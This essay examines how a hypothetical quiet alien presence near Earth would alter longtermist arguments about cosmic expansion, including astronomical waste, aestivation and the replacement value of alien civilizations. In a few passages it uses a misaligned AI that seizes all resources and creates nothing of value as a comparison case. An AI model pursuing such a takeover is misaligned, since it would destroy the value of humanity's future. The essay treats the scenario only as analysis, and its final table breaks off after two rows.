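# How a watching alien presence would change plans for cosmic expansion by humans and AI

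## What a watching presence would be, and how it could go unseen

In much writing about the far future, humans, or machines they build, leave the Solar System, settle around other stars and put the matter and energy there to use over millions of years. This picture usually assumes that nobody else holds the territory, and that whoever controls the first superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, will decide what happens to that territory. Writers who hold this view worry most about misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject, because it could take the territory for itself.

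If an older and stronger civilization were already near Earth and watching, the first assumption would be false and the second doubtful. No such presence is confirmed. The question here is what would follow if one existed.

### Four features

A watching presence is a hypothetical civilization, or its machines, that is older and far stronger than human civilization. It is near enough to observe Earth in detail and act on it without long delay, and it is quiet, meaning it does not show itself openly. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding uses "near aliens" for much the same thing, and he counts a scattered web of advanced probes as a civilization even if no living creature travels with it.

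Aliens close enough to watch Earth would probably be much older and more powerful than human civilization. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson finds it hard to imagine a common cause that would make two civilizations arise within a hundred thousand years of each other in a universe 14 billion years old. If visitors can reach Earth and humans cannot yet reach them, the visitors probably passed the present human level of technology millions of years ago.

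Several other possibilities share some of these features. A distant civilization may be as old and powerful, but nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization a thousand light years away learns of events on Earth a thousand years late and needs at least another thousand to respond. A dead probe in orbit would prove that somebody once came, but it could not observe or decide anything. A visible invader would be near and powerful, but everyone would know it was there. Someone running the human world as a computer simulation might also watch and interfere, but from outside the physical universe. They would not have had to travel and could make the sky look any way they liked, so the puzzles below about distance and empty space would not arise.

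### Why the sky seems to rule it out

A civilization able to reach Earth should be able to reach many other places too. It would likely use self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, one probe becomes about 550 billion after thirty-nine generations. That is more than the number of planets in the Milky Way, which an estimate cited by Vinding puts at 100 to 300 billion. Travel time is also a weak obstacle. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe traveling at a tenth of light speed could cross it in a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

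Expansion on this scale should be visible from far away, because surrounding stars with collectors to catch their light, or taking planets apart for material, would change how those places look. Astronomers have found no signs of such projects. This is the basis of an argument that Vinding labels the "big empty universe": if advanced civilizations were common enough for one to be here, some of them should have built something visible elsewhere, and since nobody sees such works, probably nobody is here.

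One reason we might not see other civilizations is that we see distant places as they were long ago, so anything built there recently would not be visible yet. Vinding gives an example with one advanced civilization in every sphere 300 million light years in radius. If the nearest ones arose about 600 million years ago, one of them could have reached Earth by now, while the light now reaching us from most others left before they had built anything. The sky could then look as it does even if one in three civilizations were of the conspicuous kind.

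That example explains the neighbours but not the visitors. Light travels faster than any probe, so if a civilization's probes have arrived, light that left its home region before they did has arrived too. If the civilization had engineered that region on a large enough scale before launching them, we could see the results. Once its probes were in the Milky Way, they could have used this galaxy's material, but they apparently left it alone. A watching presence therefore needs a reason for restraint that holds for a very long time.

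### Hanson's two surviving options

In his Overcoming Bias essay *UFOs*, Hanson lists four explanations for a universe that looks dead. Civilizations may arise so rarely that the nearest is too far away to see or reach. They may be common but unable to travel between stars or to make large visible changes. They may be common and travel everywhere, but enforce rules against visible changes. Or they may arise rarely but in small clumps, so that the first to appear in a clump can control the rest.

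Only the last two allow aliens to be here now. Hanson distrusts universal enforcement because it needs too many independent parties to keep the same secret. He prefers the clumps, and proposes that they form through panspermia, the spread of simple life from one planet to another on rocks. Life begins on one planet by an extremely rare accident, which he estimates in his own research happens about once per million galaxies. Billions of years later, an impact throws a rock from that planet into space, and the rock drifts for millions of years until it seeds the crowded nursery in which the Sun and thousands of other stars are forming. Other rocks then carry life to many of the young systems. The stars drift apart, life evolves separately around each, and one of Earth's siblings produces a civilization long before Earth does, whose members go looking for the other siblings.

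In this story, other galaxies look dead because life hardly ever starts, while the Milky Way looks untouched because the one civilization that got there first has a rule against visible change and keeps to it. The clump explanation still requires the rule, but only one civilization has to obey it. The story also requires that life crossed between stars, that a sibling came first, and that its rule has lasted for perhaps a hundred million years.

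Hanson writes that he only wants to show that the idea "isn't crazy". His friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan describes their bet about it on Econlib. Hanson paid Caplan 10 dollars in advance, and Caplan will owe him 10,000 dollars, growing at 5 percent a year from 2021, if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth in their lifetimes. Caplan is virtually sure that aliens are not visiting now, and he reports that Hanson also doubts that they are.

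### Quiet expansion and the value of watching

Vinding has proposed a more general model, which he calls quiet expansion. In Hanson's best-known work on aliens, "grabby" civilizations spread fast and remake the space they occupy, which prevents new civilizations from arising there. Vinding's quiet expansionists spread just as widely but make no changes that others could see from afar. They let life develop and step in only to keep a young civilization from becoming a rival.

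Vinding suggests several reasons a civilization might expand and then leave nearly everything unused. Keeping its outposts small may make it easier to prevent drift and conflict among them. It may want to hide from enemies it has not met, and uncertainty about them could be reason enough. Or advanced civilizations may have settled on restraint to avoid large wars, much as states don't seize international waters because others would unite against them.

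All these motives are vulnerable to a single dissenting faction, which could end the silence by starting to build. Vinding replies that a small faction would face a far larger majority able to chase it down, and that the earliest civilization in a region could impose its policy on everyone who came later. This is reasonable, but it assumes discipline over millions of years, which no human institution has come close to. Loud expansionists can also use the full output of the stars they take, and if that lets them spread faster, they should occupy more of the universe than the quiet ones. Vinding doubts that they would spread faster, since scouts at the frontier may gain little from huge structures behind them, and either kind may reach the physical speed limit anyway.

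Vinding finds some support in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own existence as an observer. Loud expansion prevents civilizations like the human one from appearing, while quiet expansion allows them. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like oneself, this supports theories in which quiet expansionists are numerous. Under the self-sampling assumption, which treats oneself as a random draw from the observers within a given theory, it suggests that in a universe with both kinds, Earth more likely lies in quiet territory. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions, and Vinding offers the argument as something to consider. It mainly compares quiet expansion with loud expansion, and gives little reason to prefer either to a universe in which nobody can travel between stars, where young civilizations would also survive undisturbed.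 Moreover, Hanson's model was meant to explain why humans appear so early in cosmic history, which would be because loud expansionists leave no room for latecomers. Quiet expansion by itself doesn't prevent civilizations from appearing later. Vinding answers that humans may not be early at all, and that quiet civilizations might prevent new life from arising at some later stage.

Vinding thinks the most plausible motive for a presence at Earth is to gain information. Planets with complex life may be very rare even for a civilization that can search thousands of galaxies, so it would learn a lot from each one about the paths evolution can take. If expanding civilizations will one day meet, studying young ones within reach may also be the best available way to prepare. Simulations could provide some of this knowledge, but they would be more accurate with data from real histories, including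 those of species that never built a civilization but might have in slightly different circumstances.

This motive also explains the silence. Researchers who study animals or human communities can spoil what they study by interfering with it, so they have developed unobtrusive methods. Watchers who want to know how life on Earth develops would likewise learn most by leaving it undisturbed. A strange sky would disturb it too, so they would also have a reason to leave the visible stars alone, though this would mean giving up an enormous amount if they had any other use for them. Hanson's visitors, by contrast, would let themselves be glimpsed now and then to impress humans and win their deference.

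Vinding cites a Twitter poll by Hanson in which more than 65 percent of 1,243 responses chose the study of independently evolved life as most likely to be aliens' strongest motive for visiting. The poll is evidence about human intuitions, not about what aliens want. Vinding also grants that researchers sometimes experiment, so this information motive is compatible with occasional appearances and, to some extent, even with open and continuous intervention. He roughly estimates that watchers with this motive would avoid being clearly visible about three times in four, counting cases where people occasionally glimpse them.

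### The evidence, and the sceptic's reply

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official US term for what most people call UFOs. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, made public in July 2026, AARO attributed all 370 cases it had resolved to ordinary things such as balloons, birds, satellites and aircraft. It archived 191 of 319 new reports because they had too little data. The government has also been releasing files on unresolved cases since May 2026, and AARO's *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* defines these as cases on which it "is unable to make a definitive determination". Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, reports that AARO has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology in any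 case.

No alien presence has been confirmed. Calling a sighting "unresolved" means only that nobody knows what the object was, not that nothing ordinary could explain it.

Even if quiet watchers are conceivable, a sceptic can object that the idea is impossible to test. A presence that hides perfectly fits an empty sky, blurred photographs, and the discovery that every photograph shows a balloon. Since it fits any observation, no observation supports it. One reader who replied to Hanson on Overcoming Bias compared the reasoning to arguments for a God who appears only in ways that look like hallucinations or everyday events. The same reader offered a simpler explanation for the blur, which is that people recognise an object as mundane when they see it clearly, so only the unclear cases remain. The AARO archive, a collection of cases with insufficient data, is roughly what this explanation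 would predict.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the objection exact. Let W stand for the hypothesis that watchers are here, and E for what people have observed:

P(W | E) / P(not W | E) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(E | W) / P(E | not W)]

If the watchers hide perfectly, the probability of seeing no trace of them is 1. If there are no watchers, it is very nearly 1. The last fraction is then about 1, so observation on Earth leaves the odds almost unchanged. The odds still depend on how likely the hypothesis was at the start, given what is known about life, travel and the sky.

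Vinding defends a broader hypothesis, which evidence could make less likely. He allows only about one chance in ten that aliens near Earth would leave no trace, so a complete absence of unusual sightings would cut his estimate roughly tenfold. Narrowing the hypothesis to watchers that always hide perfectly would not avoid this drop, because on his figures the narrower claim starts with only a tenth of the probability. However, Vinding thinks that conventional explanations fail for the Nimitz incident, in which US Navy personnel reported an object with extraordinary abilities, though he adds that his main argument does not rest on such reports.

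Given the current evidence, reasoning about watchers has to be conditional, which means supposing that they exist and asking what would change. Even if watchers are very improbable, this reasoning can identify the plans and moral arguments that work only if the reachable universe is empty. It is not evidence that watchers exist. How much its conclusions should affect a decision depends on how probable watchers are, which has to be estimated separately.

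The motives of watchers are also hard to predict. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people who often fail to explain human societies should not feel "very confident in predicting detailed behaviors of a completely alien civilization". He was answering critics who thought real aliens would never behave as UFOs seem to, but the caution also applies to anyone who is sure that watchers would protect Earth, restrict its growth or shut down a dangerous machine. Some conclusions follow from the four defining features alone. For example, a presence millions of years ahead of us could very probably stop a probe from leaving the Solar System. But to predict whether it would choose to, we have only analogies with human conduct and guesses about what almost any civilization would want.

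## The astronomical waste argument and the premise that nobody else is there

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) points out that stars are shining on empty space, permanently losing energy that an advanced civilization could have used to support people living worthwhile lives. The matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use are its cosmic endowment. Bostrom calls the value lost while they go unused astronomical waste. His argument works best if the reachable universe is empty.

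### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first estimates how many lives the resources could support. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he estimates has 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a typical estimate for a human brain is 10^17, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that computers can host people, he adds a biological estimate. With 10^10 people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 fewer lives.

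Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. The argument depends more on its moral assumptions. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, which seems modest for a civilization able to settle a supercluster. He also assumes that value adds up across people, so that one happy life counts no less because many others exist, and that a good counts the same whenever it occurs. Utilitarians usually accept both. He thinks other views can reach a similar conclusion if a significant part of what they value adds up in this way, and that even a moderate discount on the future need not change it.

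So far the argument seems to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Bostrom rejects that conclusion because humanity might never settle space at all. An existential risk, in his sense, is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut back its potential. A simple formula reproduces his comparison between this risk and delay:

E = p × V × (1 − d / L)

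Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the start of settlement by years or decades. If the resources available for settlement stay useful for a billion years and settlement is almost certain to happen eventually, raising its probability by one percentage point makes up for a delay of about 10 million years, or 1% of that time. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" and concludes that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority.

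Delay also shrinks the territory available for settlement, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would offset a delay of about 50 million years.

In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the cost of delaying expansion, although his practical advice is mainly about avoiding failure. A reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste* notes that writers typically use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, for instance after human extinction, and mentions "astronomical stakes" as a separate term for that cost.

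### How large the endowment is

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the estimate from one supercluster to everything humanity could ever reach. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he puts the endowment at no less than about 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 human lives simulated in detail on computers. That is 10^27 operations per life, close to what a brain performing 10^17 operations per second would use in a century.

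*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization could claim such a territory. Machines would mine Mercury, turn the material into solar collectors and use the collectors' energy to mine faster, consuming the planet in about 31 years. The collectors, now surrounding the Sun, would power fixed launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-replicating payload and the fuel to brake on arrival, and copies of the payload would spread to nearly every star in the destination galaxy.

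The speed of the probes determines how many galaxies they can catch before cosmic expansion takes them away:

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket used for braking | Galaxies within reach | Time for the Sun's collectors to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | About 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Matter and antimatter | 4.13 billion | About 2 hours 20 minutes |

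These times include spare probes, two per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, because some will hit dust on the way. With a 500-ton payload, the same launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years.

All of this extrapolates from known physics to machines that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part. If intergalactic space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, it would be problematic to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

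They also ran the calculation backwards, to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would be here by now. The total is about 2.6 million galaxies if the probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they launched five billion years ago at 99 percent of it. The physics that would let humanity settle a vast region of space would also have let an earlier civilization settle the same region.

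### What the argument takes for granted

Bostrom's argument works only if the resources have no owner, lie idle unless humans use them, and stay with whoever settles them. By calling them "our great common endowment," he treats the stars as an inheritance that nobody else has claimed. Because he expects them to lie idle, he can count everything they could have supported as lost. The large value of L depends on secure possession, since a settlement yields value for billions of years only if nobody evicts the settlers.

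Bostrom grants in a footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less certain one can be that another civilization will not have colonized significant parts of it before humans arrive. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of what humans could colonize, large enough to make his point. That reply works if the other civilizations are far away, but a presence already at Earth could have a prior claim to the Milky Way and the rest of the supercluster.

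The lack of visible aliens gives some reason to doubt that others already occupy most of the universe. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, warned that people may overestimate this chance if they have not thought carefully about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens are visible. Armstrong and Sandberg say that humanity may have an unusually strong obligation to protect its future if humans are the first or only civilization, because it could then expand into "an otherwise empty and value-less universe".

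### Watchers who use the resources

The watchers, or their relatives in other galaxies, could already be using much of the endowment without attracting notice. Armstrong and Sandberg think astronomers would be unlikely to spot a single star enclosed by collectors in a distant galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes a civilization that concentrates its computing in efficient local sites and sends only low-resource probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars. Use on the scale of Bostrom's estimate would be harder to hide, so it probably hasn't happened yet in the neighbourhood of the Milky Way.

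Bostrom's argument then treats humanity's loss and the world's loss as the same quantity. Let h be the value that humans would create with some resources, and w the value that the watchers would create with them. If humans never get the resources, humanity loses h, but the world loses only h − w. If the watchers fill the supercluster with 10^38 minds whose lives are as good as human lives would have been, nothing is wasted, even though humanity has lost as much as it would have by failing to expand in an empty universe.

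Bostrom describes what is valuable as "sentient beings living worthwhile lives", which could be anybody's lives, but his definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life that originates on Earth. He did not need to separate the value of all worthwhile lives from the value of those that originate on Earth, because in an empty universe they are equal. If somebody else is using the stars, a utilitarian who values anyone's worthwhile life need not regard human extinction as the loss of everything the endowment could have held. A person who cares about humanity's own descendants, culture or projects would still regard it as an enormous loss. The size of w determines how much of the future still depends on humans, and an occupant could also use its stars for things that are worthless or terrible.

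### Watchers who save the resources for later

Watchers might instead leave the stars alone because they plan to use them later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose this explanation for the quiet sky in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, and call it the aestivation hypothesis. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer, and the hypothesis is that the watchers are waiting because the universe is still too warm for efficient computing.

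Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Computers can avoid many erasures, but they need some to create fresh memory and correct errors. The coldest place to send the heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space, which is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, this temperature will fall exponentially for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor near 10^-30 kelvin. Energy saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could today. At that ratio, the mass of the Earth would support more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could if it were used today.

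The multiplier depends on how cold a computer can usefully run. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic system working at 10^-8 kelvin, a temperature the universe will reach in around 270 billion years. Compared with today's 3 kelvin, the gain is a factor of a few hundred million. That is still a strong reason to wait, but it would make the Earth's mass worth roughly nine hundred Suns burned today, far less than a universe.

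For the hypothesis to explain why the sky looks empty, some civilizations must have matured long before humans, spread over large volumes, solved their internal coordination problems and learned to defend their territory. At least some of them must also choose to wait, and must be almost invisible while they do. Sandberg and colleagues find this invisibility plausible because a star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass as light over its lifetime. A civilization that can turn matter directly into energy could therefore let the stars burn, since the starlight Bostrom describes as wasted on empty space would be only a small loss.

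If the watchers intend to use a star in a trillion years, leaving it idle today saves its resources for later. Human settlers who used it now would be wasting it, since they would get a tiny fraction of what it could yield. The watchers would therefore have a motive to guard it, and Sandberg and colleagues expect them to leave behind autonomous systems that stop latecomers from reducing the territory's value, for example by enforcing a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. A young civilization inside the territory would either run into a limit on its technology or eventually join the older civilization's system.

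Sandberg and colleagues also say that aestivation strengthens the astronomical waste argument, because a vastly more valuable future makes early risk reduction more important. That holds for a civilization with its own territory to save for later. If the watchers own that territory, the larger future belongs to them, and humanity's stake in it depends on how much they let humanity keep.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel dispute the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). Erasing a bit means moving its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy has to go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature determines how much energy erasure takes. But the present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an ideal heat engine running between a hot object and a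 colder one can power the erasure and put the entropy into the colder object. Each erased bit uses up one bit of the order stored in that temperature difference, however warm the background radiation is.

A civilization can go on doing this, and gains nothing by waiting, until everything it controls has reached a common temperature. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within that matter. Until then, the cooling of the sky gives it another reason to seize as much matter as possible. Their reply seems stronger than the original claim, because it needs only the ordinary laws of thermodynamics and the observation that the universe is far from equilibrium. They admit, though, that a more realistic cosmological model might overturn both sides' conclusions.

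If Bennett and colleagues are right, watchers who wanted to compute as much as possible would already be at work, so the untouched stars are evidence that any watchers don't have that motive. Bennett and colleagues add, apparently as a joke, that dark matter would be a good way to store most of the universe's mass, with a few stars left burning as public art.

Watchers could still keep a reserve for other reasons, such as to study undisturbed life, the motive Vinding considers most plausible. The knowledge they gained would have some value, but nearly all the potential that Bostrom counts would go unrealised. If they never used the stars and also kept humans away, nearly everything humanity lost would be lost to the world as well, and Bostrom's complaint would apply to the watchers' policy.

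### Watchers who hold one galaxy

In Hanson's story of a clump of related civilizations, the watchers control the Milky Way, and life hardly ever starts in other galaxies. If they kept the Milky Way for themselves and let humans go elsewhere, the loss would be small. The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10^11 stars, roughly 2.5 percent of the number Bostrom assumes for the Virgo Supercluster. It is also only one of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. Ord estimates that humanity loses nearly as large a share of the reachable galaxies with each year it delays expansion.

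Humans need only Mercury and a few hours of the Sun's energy to launch probes to other galaxies, but the probes have to cross the Milky Way first. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that dust within the Milky Way may make a launch straight from the Solar System unfeasible, and they suggest staging posts a few kiloparsecs, or roughly ten thousand light years, outside it. If the watchers stop the probes on the way, humanity loses access to billions of empty galaxies because this one is occupied.

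It is also odd that a civilization would hold one galaxy for millions of years when a few hours of one star's energy output could have taken it to other galaxies. Perhaps it could not leave, because the dust is thicker than Armstrong and Sandberg assume or the probes don't work. Humans would then probably fail too, and their endowment would never have included those galaxies. Or perhaps it could leave and decided not to. It would then have had to stop its own dissenting groups from leaving, which Armstrong and Sandberg think is best done by sending "police probes" ahead to most of the universe. Those measures might well keep humans in too. Watchers could hold one galaxy and still let others leave it, but this would need a more specific explanation than watchers who hold everything or allow nobody to expand.

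### Safety before speed

A smaller endowment does not change Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay. Let s be the share of the endowment that the watchers leave to humanity:

E = p × s × V × (1 − d / L)

The share of the endowment that humanity can have scales the benefit of a gain in p and the loss from an increase in d equally, so it cancels out when one compares them. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years of delay whether humanity can have the whole endowment or a millionth of it. Even if the watchers confined humans to the Solar System, Bostrom's figures imply that the Sun's output could run 10^25 simulated minds at once. A total utilitarian would still have a very strong reason to prevent extinction, at least if the watchers would not use the Sun equally well.

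L is more sensitive because it depends on secure possession. If the watchers planned to take everything back one million years from now, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify about ten thousand years of delay. That is a thousand times less than in Bostrom's case, but still far more than the years or decades of delay that people today could affect.

A watching presence also adds reasons for patience that were not in the original argument. In a seemingly empty universe, one could worry that somebody else would take the unclaimed galaxies while humans hesitated. If the neighbours already have a head start of millions of years, humans gain almost nothing by starting a few decades sooner. A hurried launch could also lower p by provoking the watchers to intervene. According to Sandberg and colleagues' thermodynamic argument, waiting would also raise the value of whatever humanity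 was allowed to keep.

The case for patience is weaker if the competitors are still advancing. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models civilizations that spread through space as fast as they can. He finds that almost any plausible detection of such a civilization implies some limit on one's own future expansion, and that even a very great distance reduces this limit surprisingly little. Delay then means losing territory to the other side's advancing boundary as well as to cosmic expansion. A delay of decades would still lose little, because such a race would last billions of years. Quiet watchers who reached Earth long ago are a different case, because the territory around the Sun has been within their reach all along.

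Bostrom grants that utilitarians who take a person-affecting view have a stronger reason to hurry. They count only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, so to them, failing to create new people is no loss in itself. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that people alive today will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Losing every other star to the watchers would hardly weaken this reason, because a person who hopes to live for billions of subjective years on advanced computers needs only a tiny part of one star's output.

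## How much of the future would still depend on humanity

If humans never use the stars, others may, and the value they would create with the same resources is the replacement value. This is the quantity w from the previous section, and it is zero in Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, where the universe is otherwise empty.

Two things determine w: how much of the territory others would claim, and how much good they would do with it. Let r be the share they would claim, and let v be the value they would create there, on a scale where human use of the same resources counts as 1. Then

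w = r × v

### Who else would claim the resources

Maxime Riché proposes a hypothesis about each of these unknowns in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. His Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them, so r is close to 1. His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a civilization descended from humans would create about as much value per unit of resources as the others, so v is close to 1. If both are true, the far future hardly depends on whether humans ever leave the Solar System. He calls this combination the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis and notes that it somewhat contradicts Bostrom's argument.

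In a later essay of the same series, *The convergent path to the stars*, he estimates that others would take at least 84 percent of what humanity would have taken. The figure is based on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk report by Tristan Cook. Cook extends Hanson's model of grabby civilizations, which in this case spread at close to light speed. He starts with broad ranges for the number of habitable planets and for the number and difficulty of the improbable steps that lead to intelligent life. He then gives more weight to the combinations that fit what humans observe: an advanced civilization exists on Earth, it arrived about 4.5 billion years into the planet's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, and no other civilization is visible.

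The answer depends on which of the two anthropic assumptions described earlier one accepts. Under the self-indication assumption, Cook is almost certain that many expanding civilizations lie within the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, he is about 85 percent confident that there are none. This second conclusion reverses if one is sure that planets around stars longer-lived than the Sun can support advanced life. Most civilizations would then arise much later than ours unless something stopped them, and Hanson's grabby civilizations were meant to explain why we appear so early.

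Humanity's share of the future could be small even if we see no sign of aliens. In one scenario that fits the observations especially well, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control around 22 percent of it. The chance that light from any of them reaches Earth in the next century is only about one in twenty million, because they expand almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. A civilization from Earth would end up with roughly 0.1 percent of the region it could in principle affect, though that would still include at least 100,000 galaxies.

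The 84 percent depends on a further step, which is more about decisions than beliefs. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of every person on Earth, and whatever one person decides, their copies decide too. Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the act they would be most glad to learn they had chosen, so it counts what the copies do. Worlds with many civilizations contain more copies, which makes a decision matter more there, although each civilization also gets less territory. Lukas Finnveden applied this kind of reasoning to the question in 2019, before the Center on Long-Term Risk published Cook's version. Riché uses the weakest form of this reasoning, which links a person's choice only to the choices of their exact copies.

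The 84 percent is therefore the share that a person who accepts this theory should plan on others taking, not the probability that others exist. People who count only what their own acts cause have no reason to give crowded worlds the extra weight, so for them r may be far lower. Since philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, giving a single number for r conveys more confidence than anyone can justify.

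Views on r differ widely even without the copies. In a 2023 comment that Riché quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill described a view he thinks one could reasonably hold. It gives a 90 percent chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after human extinction and a 90 percent chance that aliens would settle the systems humans would have settled, and it assumes that either would create about as much value as humans would have. If the two chances are independent, the resources go unused only one time in a hundred, and extinction would reduce the value of the far future by about one percent. Toby Ord, whose estimate of the loss from delay appeared above, replied that he thinks it more likely that humans are alone in the region they can affect, though he considers the alternative plausible enough to analyse.

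All these estimates concern distant civilizations that race for territory and change what they take. Watchers near Earth, by contrast, could have used the Milky Way long ago and apparently have not, so r would depend on their policy. If they plan to use the stars later, r could be close to 1, but if they keep the galaxy as a reserve for studying life, it could be close to zero. Discovering watchers would suggest that civilizations are common elsewhere too, unless the watchers and humans come from one of the rare clumps of related life that Hanson describes. The discovery alone would not confirm Riché's first hypothesis.

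### Whether others would use them well

Riché's argument for v close to 1 starts from the premise that nobody can predict with any precision what a civilization will do with a galaxy, let alone how its founders' traits will affect the result. Unless humans are clearly unusual in some way that matters, he argues, the best guess is that their descendants would do about as well as anyone else's. This is the mediocrity principle, the presumption that one's own case is typical.

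*The convergent path to the stars* adds that the civilizations which claim most of the universe may resemble one another more than people expect, because they have all won the same series of contests. Life based on carbon and water probably arises sooner and more often than any other kind, so it gets most of the territory. It needs planets that stay habitable for billions of years. On each planet one species comes to dominate, and it is likely to be social, live on land and be good at learning from its own kind. Within that species the advantage goes to regions with large populations and easy transport, then to countries that support science and economic freedom, and then to the firms that first sell digital products on a large scale. The traits of the small group that remains largely determine what the civilization will do in space. The paper suggests that on Earth this group might be the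 ten, or ten thousand, most influential people in AI.

These contests select for the ability to win them. This explains why alien founders might be clever, organised and rich, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would be kind or what they would consider a good use of a star. They could closely resemble humans in ability and still have very different aims. The argument about the later contests also generalises from the history of one planet, and Riché acknowledges that he does not review opposing arguments.

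The most serious of those arguments concerns where values come from. If moral truths exist and intelligent beings tend to discover them, aliens might reach the same conclusions as humans, and v could well be near 1 or above it. If there are no such truths, people can judge a future only by the values they have, or would have after careful reflection, and human descendants are likely to share more of those values than aliens would. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz take this second view. They assume that what humans would want on reflection depends partly on human culture and brain structure, and they conclude that people should prefer settlement by human descendants. However, the values of human descendants may drift far from present ones over a billion years, and the more they drift, the weaker the reason to prefer human descendants becomes.

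Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alternative species would be, because humans value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more. He thinks bonobos in our place might have been gentler, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have been much worse. Simon Knutsson suggested that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik answered that a species could also stop its internal fighting through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to its own group that does not extend to outsiders.

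Human history supports both sides. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their tribe to humans more broadly, and partly to other animals. He also cites factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries and humans' readiness for planned aggression, which is unusual among primates. He concludes that no argument on this question is likely to be robust, because we know of only one species that might colonize space. He sees this much uncertainty as a reason to improve whatever future lives there are, and to put less effort into raising or lowering the probability of extinction.

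Besides kindness, similarity to humans matters, because beings with unfamiliar minds might create little that humans would recognise as good or bad. Tomasik observes that computer minds modelled on humans might contain more of what people count as suffering, because they would be more like us. A civilization of unfamiliar minds could therefore be a safer replacement for humanity if preventing suffering matters most, but probably a poorer one if joy, friendship and art matter most.

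Neither aliens nor a misaligned AI would share human goals exactly, but the two should be distinguished. Natural selection shaped aliens' ancestors as it shaped ours, and a species that survived by cooperating may have evolved something like concern for others. Engineers train an AI to do well at chosen tasks, and it might become extremely good at them without acquiring any such concern, or without feeling anything. On this reasoning, a future run by humans who got what they wanted would be best, an average alien future second, and one run by a misaligned AI worst. The gap between aliens and AI is uncertain, though. Creatures that can feel can also be cruel, so alien futures may include worse outcomes as well as better ones. Current AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which no alien has done.

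### What extinction and a misaligned AI would cost

Suppose that human use of the resources is worth 1, and that if humanity vanished, others would take 90 percent of them and create half as much value with that share as humans would. The replacement value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the loss from extinction is 0.55. If a misaligned AI instead took everything, kept the others out, and created nothing of value, the loss would be the full 1.

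Other assumptions about the replacements give very different results:

| Share others would take | Value of their use, if ours is 1 | Replacement value | Cost of human extinction | Cost of an AI that takes everything and creates nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
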